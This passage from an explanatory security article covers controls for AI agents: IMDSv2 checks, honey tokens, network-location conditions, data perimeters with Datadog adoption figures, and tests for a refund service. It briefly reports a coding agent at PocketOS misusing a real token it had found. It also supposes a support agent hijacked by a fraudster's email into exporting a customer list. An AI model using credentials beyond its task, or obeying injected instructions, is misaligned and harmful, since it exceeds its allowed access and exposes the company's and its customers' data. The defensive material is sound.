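AWS gives its customers both kinds of call count. One metric, which Slack used, counts calls to the old version. Another, added in 2024, counts the old-version calls a machine has rejected since the customer turned that version off. Neither shows whether a machine with no recent old-version calls would still accept one. AWS's *Get the full benefits of IMDSv2 and disable IMDSv1* describes an automatic check that marks a machine as noncompliant if the old version is on, whether or not anything uses it.

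Valenzuela also recommends *honey tokens*, fake credentials that no agent has any reason to use. If the shop left one in a file and its coding agent tried it, the resulting alert would show that the agent had gone beyond its task. It wouldn't show whether an attacker was responsible, because an agent can misuse a token without being attacked, as the one at PocketOS did with a real token it had found.

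### Keeping network location as a second condition

A company that adds these checks doesn't have to stop using network location. Zero trust rules out granting access because of location alone. A tool can still refuse a caller with valid credentials if the request comes from the wrong place:

$$\text{allow} = \text{valid identity} \land \text{permitted action} \land \text{expected network}.$$

Checking both the token and the caller's network location helps when someone steals a credential. For example, malware in a software package might copy the support agent's token and send it to a thief. If the refund service accepts that token only from the agent's part of the network, the thief also has to get a program running there. AWS recommends combining these two checks for agents.

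In Amazon's cloud, such a rule is part of a *data perimeter*, which allows access only if the caller has valid credentials with the right permissions and the request comes from a trusted account or network. Datadog (2025) found that 40% of organizations used data perimeters, which it called a high number for an advanced practice. In its November 2026 study, the figure was 55%.

These figures probably overstate how many companies check the network. The organizations are all Datadog customers, and each counts if it has even one policy with a suitable condition. Some of those conditions check only which company account the caller belongs to. Datadog also added newly released conditions to its 2026 count, which may explain a little of the rise.

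Most of these perimeters are also narrow. In 2026, 47% of organizations had a perimeter in the policy of an individual storage folder, while 2.3% used the main kind of policy that can cover all of a company's accounts. When each folder has its own policy, somebody has to remember to protect every new one.

Even so, this condition suits agents better than employees. Google and the US government wanted staff to be able to work from anywhere, so they could not require the office network. The shop's support agent runs on a server that rarely moves, and nobody needs to run it from elsewhere. Someone does have to update the rule when the agent moves to a new server. The condition also works poorly for a vendor-hosted agent if the vendor's other customers share the same addresses.

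A hijacked agent on its usual server would still meet the condition, but a data perimeter can also limit where data goes. Tafani-Dereeper describes a rule under which machines in one part of the network can write only to storage in the company's own account, whatever their permissions. If a fraudster's email gave the support agent the address and password of an outside storage account, the agent could not copy the customer list there. The shop would still need outbound limits to block other routes, such as uploads to an ordinary website.

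The danger of adding a location rule is that the service may accept either a valid token or the right network instead of requiring both. Google's access proxy once temporarily let some programs connect without a certificate if they were on the new office network. This had some justification, because a computer needed a certificate to join that network. On a network that any machine can join, the same exception would again let in any caller who can reach the tool. If the shop adds a location rule, it should therefore test the refund service with a valid token from the wrong network and with no token from the right one. The service should refuse both requests.
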